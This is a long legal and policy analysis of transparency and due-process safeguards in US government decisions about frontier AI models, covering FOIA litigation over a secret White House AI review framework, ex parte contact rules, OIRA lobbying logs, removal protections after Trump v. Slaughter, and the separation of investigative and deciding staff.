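| Classified annex | A full explanation for officials, members of Congress and judges who may see it | The affected company's chance to answer the classified part |
| Private inspection by a judge | A check by someone outside the agency | Argument from the other side, and perhaps technical understanding |

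A redacted test report could omit the prompts but state that a method got past Northgate's safeguards in nine out of ten attempts. Outsiders could still ask how often the same method works on other models. If the agency also withheld the success rate, they would have no basis for such questions.

The Vaughn index comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which a law professor requested government reports on how agencies managed their staff. Officials withheld the reports on broad grounds that he could hardly contest without reading the reports. The D.C. Circuit required the government to itemise what it withheld and give a specific legal ground for each part.

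The Commerce Department already uses protective orders when it decides whether foreign companies are selling goods in the United States at unfairly low prices. Under 19 U.S.C. 1677f, lawyers for each side can see the other's confidential prices and costs if they promise not to share them, even with their clients. Companies must also file public summaries. The same section requires the department to record who attended and what they discussed whenever someone supplying facts meets privately with the officials who make or recommend the decision. The department could shut off Fable 5 without keeping any record of such meetings.

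In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that due process entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but did not require officials to disclose the classified evidence. Because the ruling rests on the Constitution, an AI developer might use it even against an export-control order that the APA does not cover. The developer would first have to show that the order took away property, as Ralls did.

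When Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act in 1974, it expressly allowed judges to inspect disputed documents in private, including classified ones. Judges tend to defer to officials about what would endanger national security, and some dislike deciding a case on evidence that only one side has seen. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased his colleagues had declined to consider classified material the government had kept from the company's lawyers.

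### What the government publishes about AI models

The government uses few of these tools for AI models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had published only a few of its more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal story in which people familiar with the matter said the administration had told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The story appeared on 9 June, three days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic.

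Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June to object (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that powerful models create security risks and that the NSA should help assess them. But he argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about serious weaknesses. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

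His DeepSeek example is easier than the general case, because a report on a foreign competitor's weaknesses suits the government and exposes no American company's secrets. Published evaluations let outsiders compare models, but nobody outside the government had one to check against the official account of the June order. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

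The administration has also kept secret the voluntary framework that officials completed in early August for reviewing models before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details. Officials went over the framework with industry staff on 4 August, and the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access.

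Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. While the government reviews a model, the developer must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

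This secrecy may weaken the scheme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry worried unbriefed companies would stay out because they knew too little about it. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, because they can prepare for a review and object to provisions they dislike, while a smaller developer cannot tell whether its next model would qualify. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

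### The lawsuit over the framework

The main attempt to obtain the framework is a lawsuit in the federal district court in Washington, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* (No. 1:26-cv-03064). It followed requests that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sent on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered the text of the framework, the companies taking part or under consideration, and the legal authority for it. The group also sought similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched in July through which the government and AI companies coordinate the repair of software flaws.

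FOIA gives agencies 20 working days to answer a request and ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite it. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) describes how agencies responded to the group's requests. The National Cyber Director's office wrote on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. BIS and the Treasury did not acknowledge the requests within ten days, and the science office told the group to deliver its request by other means.

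The resource problem may well have been real. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists 144 backlogged requests in a quarter when only 13 new ones arrived.

The group sued on 1 September. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and produce the records by the end of the month, with an index of anything they withheld. By the middle of September the science office had released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI researcher and commentator Marcus (2026) published images of many pages covered in grey boxes. The legible parts showed little more than that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

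In a joint report to the court on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to four categories. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them as the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners who get early access to models, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this step as an agreement between the two sides.

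On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office, answering for all four agencies, withheld in full the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. Reed (2026), in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, gives the same count. The office's index describes the records as follows.

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (privilege) |
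| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

Despite this refusal, the dates show that officials were telling companies which partners they had cleared. This began the day before OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6, more than a month before the framework was finished. The only record the government identified on its legal authority is a draft of the executive order. The index lists nothing on the terms of GOLD EAGLE.

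The government mainly argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It has not publicly explained how, but some reasons are easy to imagine. Foreign spies could use a list of trusted partners to learn which companies hold an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities. The framework might also describe how developers must protect such a model during the review.

Protect Democracy replies that it never asked for the sensitive material, and its *Complaint* (2026) disclaims any interest in the benchmarks or the thresholds. Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process, but section 3(b), which covers the framework, does not mention classification. The complaint also quotes a White House official who told Axios in August that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

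That remark is awkward for the government because Exemption 1 protects only properly classified information. But it does not settle the matter, because Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it, provided that it has not been released to the public and a senior official takes part in the decision. A judge would want to know when officials classified the framework and whether the companies saw it before then.

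The other grounds vary in strength. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government. A seven-page procedure written by officials does not obviously fit. The government has a better case for withholding the trusted partners' names under Exemption 4, since it took them from confidential customer lists. Exemption 5 could be the hardest to overcome if the presidential communications privilege applies. The D.C. Circuit (2025) confirmed that this privilege protects entire documents, including final ones, so the government would not have to separate facts from advice as it does with ordinary internal discussions.

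It is hard to believe that all seven pages of the framework are too dangerous to release. The court could test the claim by reading them in private, which would take less than an hour. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### Why information requests are a weak substitute

FOIA requests usually take too long to affect a decision about a model. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's restricted preview lasted 13 days. Protect Democracy, which had lawyers and a pending lawsuit, waited 12 weeks for a refusal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that people filed a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, that the backlog was the largest ever, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer even a simple request.

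Congress has also limited what a request can obtain about export decisions. Under 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), Commerce must keep licence applications, licensing decisions and related information confidential unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. A company that requested records on why officials favoured a competitor's application would probably get none.

FOIA also does not require an agency to answer criticism of the documents it releases. If the 132 pages had been fully legible and had contained a false claim about a developer, the developer could have complained to the press. In a rulemaking with a docket, the agency would have to answer significant criticism of its evidence or risk losing in court.

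FOIA also covers only records that exist and that the agency still holds. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the State Department was not withholding Henry Kissinger's notes of telephone calls he made as Secretary of State, because he had moved them to the Library of Congress before journalists asked for them. Officials can avoid leaving a record in the agency's systems by using a private messaging app. The Federal Records Act requires them to copy official messages from such apps to a government account within 20 days, but it relies on the officials to do so. Techdirt describes a lawsuit in which a journalist and an advocacy group allege that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, hid his use of the app Signal from people seeking his communications.

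Protect Democracy's request specifically included notes of meetings and telephone conversations. But if no official wrote down the other companies' calls about Fable 5, a FOIA request won't reveal who made them or what the callers asked for.

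## Contacts that run through the White House

Andy Jassy gave his warning about Fable 5 to White House staff and the Treasury Secretary. None of the officials known to have heard it worked at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. A company that wants to influence an agency can often take the same indirect route, by persuading a presidential adviser who then raises the matter with the agency. This is known as the conduit problem.

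Suppose Northgate, the imaginary AI developer, wants an agency to withdraw a competitor's model. If Northgate calls the agency, it may break a ban on private contacts or have to file a summary of the call. If it instead calls a White House adviser, who tells the head of the agency that the White House is worried about the model, the agency may see only a conversation between two officials and never learn that the worry came from Northgate.

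Section 557(d) partly covers this, because it forbids knowingly causing a prohibited contact in a formal case. But the competitor would have to find out about both conversations and show that Northgate meant the adviser to pass its message on. Intent is hard to show if the adviser came to agree with Northgate and gave the agency his own opinion.

### The President's authority and the company's rights

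The Constitution gives executive power to the President, and voters can hold him responsible for what agencies do only if he can direct them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court wrote that he may "supervise and guide" how officials interpret the statutes they carry out. A President who heard that an AI model could help attackers shut down hospitals would have good reason to ask the Commerce Secretary what the department was doing about it. He may also need to talk to departments to settle disagreements between them.

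On the other hand, a company whose product is at stake needs a decision from someone who has considered its evidence. If the official who held the hearing then decides as the White House tells her, the hearing was pointless. The Court recognised this too in *Myers*, saying that some officials have "quasi-judicial" duties, in which they decide the rights of particular people after a hearing, much as a judge would. It said that a President cannot properly control their decision in a particular case, but that he could still treat the decision afterwards as a reason to remove the official.

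These principles are hardest to reconcile when a decision concerns both one company's rights and national security, as the June order did.

### The spotted owl case

The leading decision on White House pressure in formal cases is the Ninth Circuit's *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993). The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to do anything likely to jeopardise a protected species, but a seven-member committee can grant exemptions. The committee is nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can decide whether a species survives. Its members include three Cabinet or military department secretaries, the heads of the EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and the President's chief economic adviser.

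The Bureau of Land Management wanted to sell timber from 44 areas of Oregon forest where the northern spotted owl lived. On 15 May 1992 the committee exempted 13 of the sales by five votes to two. An exemption needs five votes, so it would have failed if one of the five had voted no.

Nine days earlier, the Associated Press and Reuters, both relying on anonymous officials, had reported that the White House had summoned at least three members and pressed them to vote for the exemption. According to the Associated Press, Interior Secretary Manuel Lujan, who chaired the committee, attended the meetings with Clayton Yeutter, President George H. W. Bush's domestic policy adviser. Lujan's spokesman confirmed one meeting but said nobody in the administration would dictate a member's vote.

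Environmental groups challenged the exemption in court. Their lawyer, Victor Sher, gave the judges a more detailed account, also from unnamed officials. He said John Knauss, the head of NOAA, had met Yeutter and other White House staff on 28 April and several times after that, and that the two offices had kept in touch by telephone and fax. William Reilly, the head of the EPA, had met them on 5 and 13 May. Knauss voted for the exemption and Reilly against it. Sher's sources believed the pressure might have changed at least one vote. They also said White House staff had commented, on the morning of the vote, on drafts of an amendment that became part of the decision.

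This evidence was second-hand, but the government neither confirmed nor denied it, arguing instead that such contacts would have been lawful. The court disagreed because the statute required the committee to decide on the record after a hearing. That made the case a formal adjudication, so the ban in section 557(d) applied.

The government argued that the President was not an "interested person" because his interest was no greater than the public's. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, writing for the court, replied that the head of the government has an interest in every agency proceeding, and that no one's private message is more likely to sway an agency. The government also argued that the White House was not "outside the agency", since nearly all the committee's members were executive officials. Reinhardt cited *Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, a 1954 Supreme Court case about a deportation. The Attorney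 General had appointed the members of an immigration appeals board and could dismiss them, but the Court held that he could not dictate their decision while his own regulations left it to them. Congress had likewise given the decision on exemptions to the committee, not the President.

Finally, the government argued that the ban would unconstitutionally limit the President's power to supervise his subordinates. Reinhardt held that any effect on that power was slight, and that Congress had good reason to keep formal cases free of private lobbying.

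Judge Alfred Goodwin agreed that the ban covered White House staff and Cabinet officials. But he would not have decided whether it covered a President personally, because nobody had alleged that Bush himself had contacted a member. A later court could use his objection to read that part of the ruling narrowly.

The judges sent the case back for a hearing before a specially appointed administrative law judge, who was to establish what contacts had taken place, where they came from and what effect they had. They did not cancel the exemption or let the environmental groups question White House staff immediately. The court could wait because an injunction was already blocking the timber sales. A developer whose model was off the market would lose customers every day such a hearing continued.

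The ruling also addresses only half of the conduit problem. It prohibits private talks between the White House and the people deciding a formal case, but still allows a timber company or an AI company to lobby the White House.

### The log at the White House regulatory office

*Sierra Club v. Costle* lets the President and his staff press an agency in private about general rules. The main safeguard is a disclosure system that Presidents have imposed on one of their own offices, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA reviews important draft rules before agencies publish them and can ask for changes.

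When President Reagan gave OIRA this role in 1981, critics complained that businesses were meeting its staff off the record. Later in the decade OIRA undertook to send the EPA copies of outsiders' letters about its rules and to tell it about their calls. President Clinton went further in 1993 with an order that covered other agencies and made a log public. Section 6(b)(4) of the order, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), sets these requirements for a rule under review:

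- Only OIRA's administrator or a particular designee may take calls or meetings that outsiders request about the substance of the rule.
- OIRA must invite the agency that wrote the rule to any meeting with outsiders.
- Within 10 working days, OIRA must send the agency any written messages from outsiders, along with the dates of conversations and the names of those who took part.
- OIRA must keep a public log of the dates, names and subjects of these conversations, and note the written messages it has forwarded.

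Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration* explains that OIRA also posts the documents that visitors bring. But the log only has to give the subject of a conversation. If Northgate met OIRA about an AI testing rule, readers would learn the date and who attended, but perhaps not that Northgate had asked for a threshold of 70%. Under the FCC's rules, Northgate would have to summarise its arguments.

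Section 7 of the order comes closer to solving the conduit problem, but it applies only while the President or Vice President is considering a dispute over a rule. During that time, outsiders who want to influence White House advisers must do so in writing, and the advisers must forward the message to the agency for its public docket. If a lobbyist telephones, the adviser is supposed to tell her to write instead.

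A larger gap in the log is that it covers only contacts between OIRA and people outside the executive branch. If a lobbyist persuades a White House adviser, and the adviser then calls OIRA, neither conversation has to appear in the log. No one can sue over a missing entry either, because under section 10 the order creates no enforceable rights.

### What researchers found in the logs

GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003) examined 85 draft rules from nine health, safety and environmental agencies. Each had been changed during OIRA's review or returned to the agency between July 2001 and June 2002. OIRA significantly affected 25 of them. Outsiders had contacted OIRA about 11 of those 25, and in seven of these cases at least some of OIRA's recommendations resembled what the outsiders wanted. GAO could not tell whether the contacts made a difference, since OIRA might have reached the same view without them.

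Poor records were part of the difficulty. Clinton's order requires agencies to identify the changes made during the review and those that OIRA suggested. In 1998 the GAO found complete documentation for only about a quarter of 122 rules. In the 2003 study, between 45% and 62% of rules had complete files, depending on the requirement. OIRA also said that it could have its greatest influence in informal discussions before an agency submitted a draft, but it maintained that agencies did not have to document changes from that period. OIRA officials told the GAO that they mostly dealt with agencies by telephone or in person, which leaves few documents to disclose.

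GAO made eight recommendations in 2003, and the White House budget office, which includes OIRA, carried out one. As a result, the log now shows more clearly which rule a meeting concerned and whom the visitors represented. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) made four more recommendations about documenting OIRA's changes to rules. The budget office said they had merit but had adopted none of them by 2014.

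The most careful statistical study is *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), by the political scientists Haeder and Yackee. They examined 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outside groups had lobbied OIRA on 126 of them, or about 8%. For 119 of these, the researchers used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft that went to OIRA with the published rule. The software measured how much of the text differed, ignoring small changes in punctuation and layout. The median difference was 11%, and the largest was 86%.

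Rules changed more when more groups lobbied. Each additional group was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, after controlling for the rule's length, economic importance and how often OIRA had reviewed it before. Each additional meeting attended only by industry was associated with 2.3 points more. In one case, drug companies lobbied OIRA about a rule on inhalers, and one group asked to delay the date affecting a common asthma drug. The final rule gave that drug an extra year. No public-interest group had lobbied OIRA on the rule.

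Haeder and Yackee report no similar effect for public-interest groups. Their estimate for each meeting attended only by such groups was about five points, higher than the figure for industry, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study therefore gives good evidence that rules change more when industry lobbies alone, but it does not show that OIRA ignores everyone else.

The researchers also warn that lobbying may not have caused the changes, since a rule with obvious problems might both attract lobbyists and need more rewriting. Their measure also does not show whether a change made a rule stricter or weaker. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, denies that the meetings influence its decisions, according to Brookings.

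Access is uneven. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, found in an earlier count that 65% of the people at these meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public-interest groups (*New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway*). OIRA generally meets anyone who asks, so the imbalance mostly reflects who has the time and knowledge to ask. The count was possible only because the meetings were logged.

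### Why orders about one model leave no trace

Clinton's order defines a rule as a statement of "general applicability and future effect" that an agency intends to have the force of law. A Commerce Department regulation restricting exports of every AI model above a certain capability level would probably count as a rule. The order exempts most rules about military and foreign affairs, but not those about exporting non-defence goods and services. If AI companies lobbied OIRA about the draft, their names would appear in the log.

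An is-informed letter to one company is not a general rule, so OIRA does not review it and has nothing to log. The same is true when the NSA designates a particular model or the White House asks a company to delay a launch. The voluntary framework does not meet the definition of a rule either, because it lacks the force of law.

*Portland Audubon* does not fill this gap, since it applies only where a statute requires a formal hearing. White House staff can therefore privately press an agency about a single model, and a competitor can privately press the White House, and neither has to disclose it. The affected company's best argument would be the remark in *Costle* about putting White House conversations on the record in adjudications. But the court was not deciding an adjudication when it made that remark, and the company would first have to learn that the conversation had taken place.

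### Making the regulator independent

Congress used to have another way to limit the White House's influence over a decision, which was to give the decision to a commission whose members served fixed terms. The President could remove those members only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and Congress copied it for dozens of other bodies.

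President Trump rejected this arrangement in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) quotes the order's aim of ensuring "Presidential supervision and control of the entire executive branch". The order made agencies such as the FTC send their important draft rules to OIRA, which had not previously reviewed them. If the FTC now proposed a rule on AI safety claims, developers could lobby the FTC and then lobby OIRA to change the rule, though OIRA would at least have to log its contacts with them.

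From the start of his second term, Trump also dismissed commissioners without giving the reasons the statutes required. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter of the FTC, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so he must be able to remove at will the officials who use it. In the majority's view, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, including by issuing regulations and deciding cases.

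A commission that decided whether companies could release AI models would almost certainly meet that description. On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have. The three dissenting justices asked why only monetary policy should get an exception.

Congress could still create an AI commission with members from both parties, but it probably could not stop a President from firing those members over a decision about a model. That weakens any ban on private contacts, because a commissioner who wanted to keep her job could tell from the President's public praise of a developer how he wanted her to vote.

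The ruling still leaves Congress free to regulate procedure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules such as those in the APA. It suggests Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree. On a commission split three to two between the parties, a rule requiring four votes would give the minority a veto. The veto would make it harder for a President to get a favoured company's model approved, but it could also stop the commission from withdrawing a dangerous one. If too many seats were empty, the commission could neither approve models nor withdraw them.

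*Slaughter* also raises doubts about *Portland Audubon*, which cited *Humphrey's Executor*, but the better view is that the ban survives, at least for White House staff. The government could now argue that a President responsible for every agency decision must be free to discuss each one. But the President could already remove six of the seven members of the Endangered Species Committee at will, and the Ninth Circuit still applied the ban. The power to dismiss an official for a bad decision is also different from a right to influence that decision in secret, and due process protects the company whether or not the agency is independent. The case for applying the ban to the President personally is weaker, as Goodwin's doubts in 1993 suggested.

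### Advisers with money in the industry

A few people in the White House handle much of the government's AI policy. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reported that Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, spent eight months coordinating the departments responsible for it. A company that persuaded someone in her position would hardly need to approach the departments separately.

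Some advisers also have a financial interest in the companies their advice affects. The venture capitalist David Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, a status for temporary staff who may work up to 130 days a year. According to Lai and Lowenkron's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024), he did not have to sell his investments or publish a list of them. He did have to stay out of matters that could affect his investments.

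The White House then gave him waivers from that restriction. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sacks had sold some technology holdings, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" because they lacked rigorous, objective analysis. The investments do not prove that Sacks gave biased advice. However, an adviser with that many investments could help or hurt companies he has invested in on almost any AI question, even if no lobbyist contacts him.

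The limit on working days caused a separate dispute. In September 2025 Senator Warren's office (2025) released a letter asking Sacks how many days he had worked and whether he had exceeded the limit. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he left the post in March 2026, having used up his 130 days. He had already left when he publicly defended the order against Anthropic that June.

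As a part-time special government employee, Sacks probably counted as a member of the executive branch, so a call from him to OIRA about an AI rule would not have belonged in the public log. The same call would have belonged there if he had made it as a private investor.

Sacks moved from that job to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he co-chairs with the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The council's members include Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which develops AI models. Federal law generally opens the formal meetings of such councils to the public, but not a member's private conversations with the chairs. The NSA must consult Kratsios, among other officials, before it designates a covered frontier model, which could be a Meta competitor's.

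## Separating those who investigate from those who decide

An official who refuses every call from lobbyists and the White House can still be influenced in private by her own staff. Suppose engineers at an AI agency have spent two months testing a model made by Northgate, the imaginary developer, and consider it dangerous. Northgate disputes their results at a hearing. If the engineers then meet alone with the deciding official and explain why Northgate is wrong, the company cannot respond. Staff influence can also favor Northgate, because an engineer who talks to its people every day may come to share their view of a problem and present it to the official as her own.

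Section 557(d) of the APA bans private contacts only with people outside the agency. Section 554(d) covers insiders by separating the staff who build a case from the people who decide it.

### What section 554(d) requires

A deportation case from 1950, *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath*, shows the mixing of roles that Congress wanted to stop. The immigration inspector who presided over the hearing also had to question the witnesses, present the evidence for deportation and draft the decision. He might also have to add a charge of his own. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this arrangement was contrary to the purpose of the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress exempted deportation hearings from the act later that year.

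Section 554(d), as *Administrative Practice and Procedure* reproduces it, applies to formal adjudications and sets four requirements:

- The official who hears the evidence must normally write the initial or recommended decision herself.
- She may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part.
- She may not work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency.
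- Staff who investigate or prosecute a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise on the decision. They may still appear openly as witnesses or lawyers.

One of the engineers could therefore testify that Northgate's model wrote working attack code in 14 of 20 attempts, and Northgate's lawyers could cross-examine her. She could not afterwards tell the hearing officer privately that the lawyers had missed the point. If she did, section 554(d) would not require anyone to put the conversation on the record, whereas section 557(d) does require this for conversations with outsiders.

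The section does not apply to applications for initial licences, to cases about the rates, facilities or practices of public utilities and carriers, or to the agency's own heads. Because the heads are exempt, a commissioner can vote to bring a case and later vote on the result. *Separation of Functions* (1984), an article on energy law, explains that Congress restricted employees below the agency's heads, so investigators still may not advise the heads on the decision.

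### Why a new model's licence could escape the rule

The exception for initial licences matters most for AI. The APA lists granting a licence separately from renewing, amending or revoking one. It does not define "initial", but a developer's first application to release a model is an obvious example. If each new model needed its own licence, section 554(d) would not apply to the decision whether to allow its release.

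The engineers could then brief the deciding official privately about Northgate's application, even on disputed facts. A competitor who did the same would breach section 557(d). If the agency later tried to revoke the licence, the engineers who had investigated the model could not take part in that decision. An updated version of an approved model is harder to classify because a court might treat its licence as either new or an amendment.

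Defenders of the exception usually argue that a licensing agency is making a technical judgement about the future rather than accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and that its heads need help from the staff who understand the technology. This is fair when everyone agrees about the facts of an application. It is less convincing when the agency's engineers and the developer disagree about what a test showed, because the deciding official then hears one side's reply in private.

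Congress can remove the exception when it writes a licensing law. In 1961 it did so for broadcasting and telecommunications by applying section 554(d) to initial licences under the Communications Act, according to the notes to that act on CustomsMobile.

### What the Constitution adds

Due process gives a company only limited protection if no statute separates these roles. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor who performed abortions and planned to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence. He argued that the board could not fairly judge charges from its own investigation. The U.S. Supreme Court held that combining the two functions does not, "without more", create an unconstitutional risk of bias. The justices presumed that the board's members were honest and compared them to judges, who may approve an arrest warrant and later preside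 at the trial.

Courts have been stricter when one person holds both roles in the same case. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a judge could not hear a prisoner's death-penalty case because, as a prosecutor, he had personally approved seeking the death penalty. The Arizona Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an administrative case in *Horne v. Polk* (2017). Sheila Polk, a county attorney, had issued an order finding that two people broke campaign finance law. She then helped prepare the case against them before an administrative law judge, and afterwards made the final decision herself. The court held that this violated due process. The accused learned of her work on the prosecution only during their appeal, when she acknowledged it in a brief.

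If a federal court adopted the *Horne* rule, an AI official who personally built the case for withdrawing a model and then ruled on it would probably violate the rule, but an official who only took private advice from the engineers probably would not, unless there was further evidence of bias.

### Separated staff inside one agency

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power stations, both investigates and decides disputed issues. Its *Separation of functions* rule in the eCFR bars staff who investigate or litigate a disputed issue from privately advising the commissioners, the hearing judges or their assistants on it. These staff can give advice in writing if every party gets a copy, or orally if every party has notice and a chance to respond.

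The rule also allows some private conversations. If an AI agency copied it, a commissioner could privately put some questions, but not others, to the engineer who tested Northgate's model.

| The commissioner's question | May the engineer answer in private? |
|---|---|
| Has the hearing finished? | Yes, because it concerns only the status of the case |
| How do tests of hacking ability work in general? | Yes, if nobody in the case disputes the explanation |
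| Is Northgate's score reliable? | No, if Northgate disputes the score |
| Should the agency investigate another developer? | Yes, but neither of them may link the answer to Northgate's case |

The engineer cannot get around the rule by briefing a commissioner's assistant, because the NRC forbids its deciding staff to pass on a banned message. An official who receives one must put it on the public record and send it to the parties. If a decision is "stated to rest" on something an official learned in a permitted conversation, the record must include that information and the parties must be able to dispute it. But an official who relies on the information without saying so would escape this requirement.

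These are detailed distinctions to apply to everyday office conversation. *Restricted Communications at the NRC*, a 2007 law review article, covers the agency's communication rules in more than 90 pages.

The NRC's rule goes further than the APA in covering disputed issues in applications for initial licences, but it does not apply when nobody contests the application. That could be a serious gap for AI. If Northgate and the engineers agreed that a model was safe, and no outsider had joined the case, the engineers could brief the commissioners privately, just when the commissioners would most need to know whether the engineers had grown too close to the company.

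### A separate tribunal or a court

Congress can also give the decision to another body. The Labor Department inspects workplaces and proposes penalties for safety violations, but the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a separate three-member tribunal, hears employers' challenges. The department's inspectors appear before the tribunal as one side in a dispute and share no office, budget or boss with its members.

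This separation has drawbacks. The tribunal needs its own expertise, and it can stop working if the President and Senate leave its seats empty. The workplace tribunal lost its quorum in April 2023 and could not decide cases for more than two years. A tribunal that ruled on AI models would also be part of the executive branch. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss its members at will, so separating it from the testers would not make it independent of the White House.

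A federal court would separate the decision from the investigation most fully, since its judges have life tenure and neither side may lobby them privately. The agency would have to sue and prove its case with evidence the developer could see, apart from any classified material. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours. But few judges know much about testing AI models, and a full trial could last longer than a model stays on the market.

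### What *Jarkesy* changes

For some penalties, Congress can no longer choose freely between these designs. The SEC, which regulates the securities markets, accused George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, of fraud, tried him in its own system, and ordered him and his firm to pay $300,000. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that he was entitled to a jury. They reasoned that securities fraud closely resembles the fraud that courts have tried for centuries, and that civil penalties are meant to punish, which courts of law traditionally did.

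Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, cited a study that found the SEC won about 90% of contested cases before its own judges and 69% in court. That gap may partly reflect which cases the SEC chose to bring in each place.

A developer fined for lying to customers about a model's safety could probably demand a jury, because the offense resembles fraud. The right to a jury is less certain when the fine is for failing to submit a model for testing. The majority did not overrule *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that let the workplace safety tribunal impose penalties because Congress had created safety duties that did not exist at common law, but it read that decision narrowly. An agency may also be able to impose fines for breaching export controls without a jury, since the Court has treated foreign commerce as one of the areas where none is required.

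*Jarkesy* concerned monetary penalties and did not give developers a right to a jury trial before an agency refuses or withdraws permission to release a model. Separating investigators from decision-makers inside the agency would therefore still matter for those decisions.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes another route for fines. The FCC had fined four telephone companies for failing to protect customers' location data. AT&T's fine was about $57 million. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld this system eight to one, because a company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department wins a fresh jury trial. Until then, the FCC cannot charge interest or hold the unpaid fine against the company.

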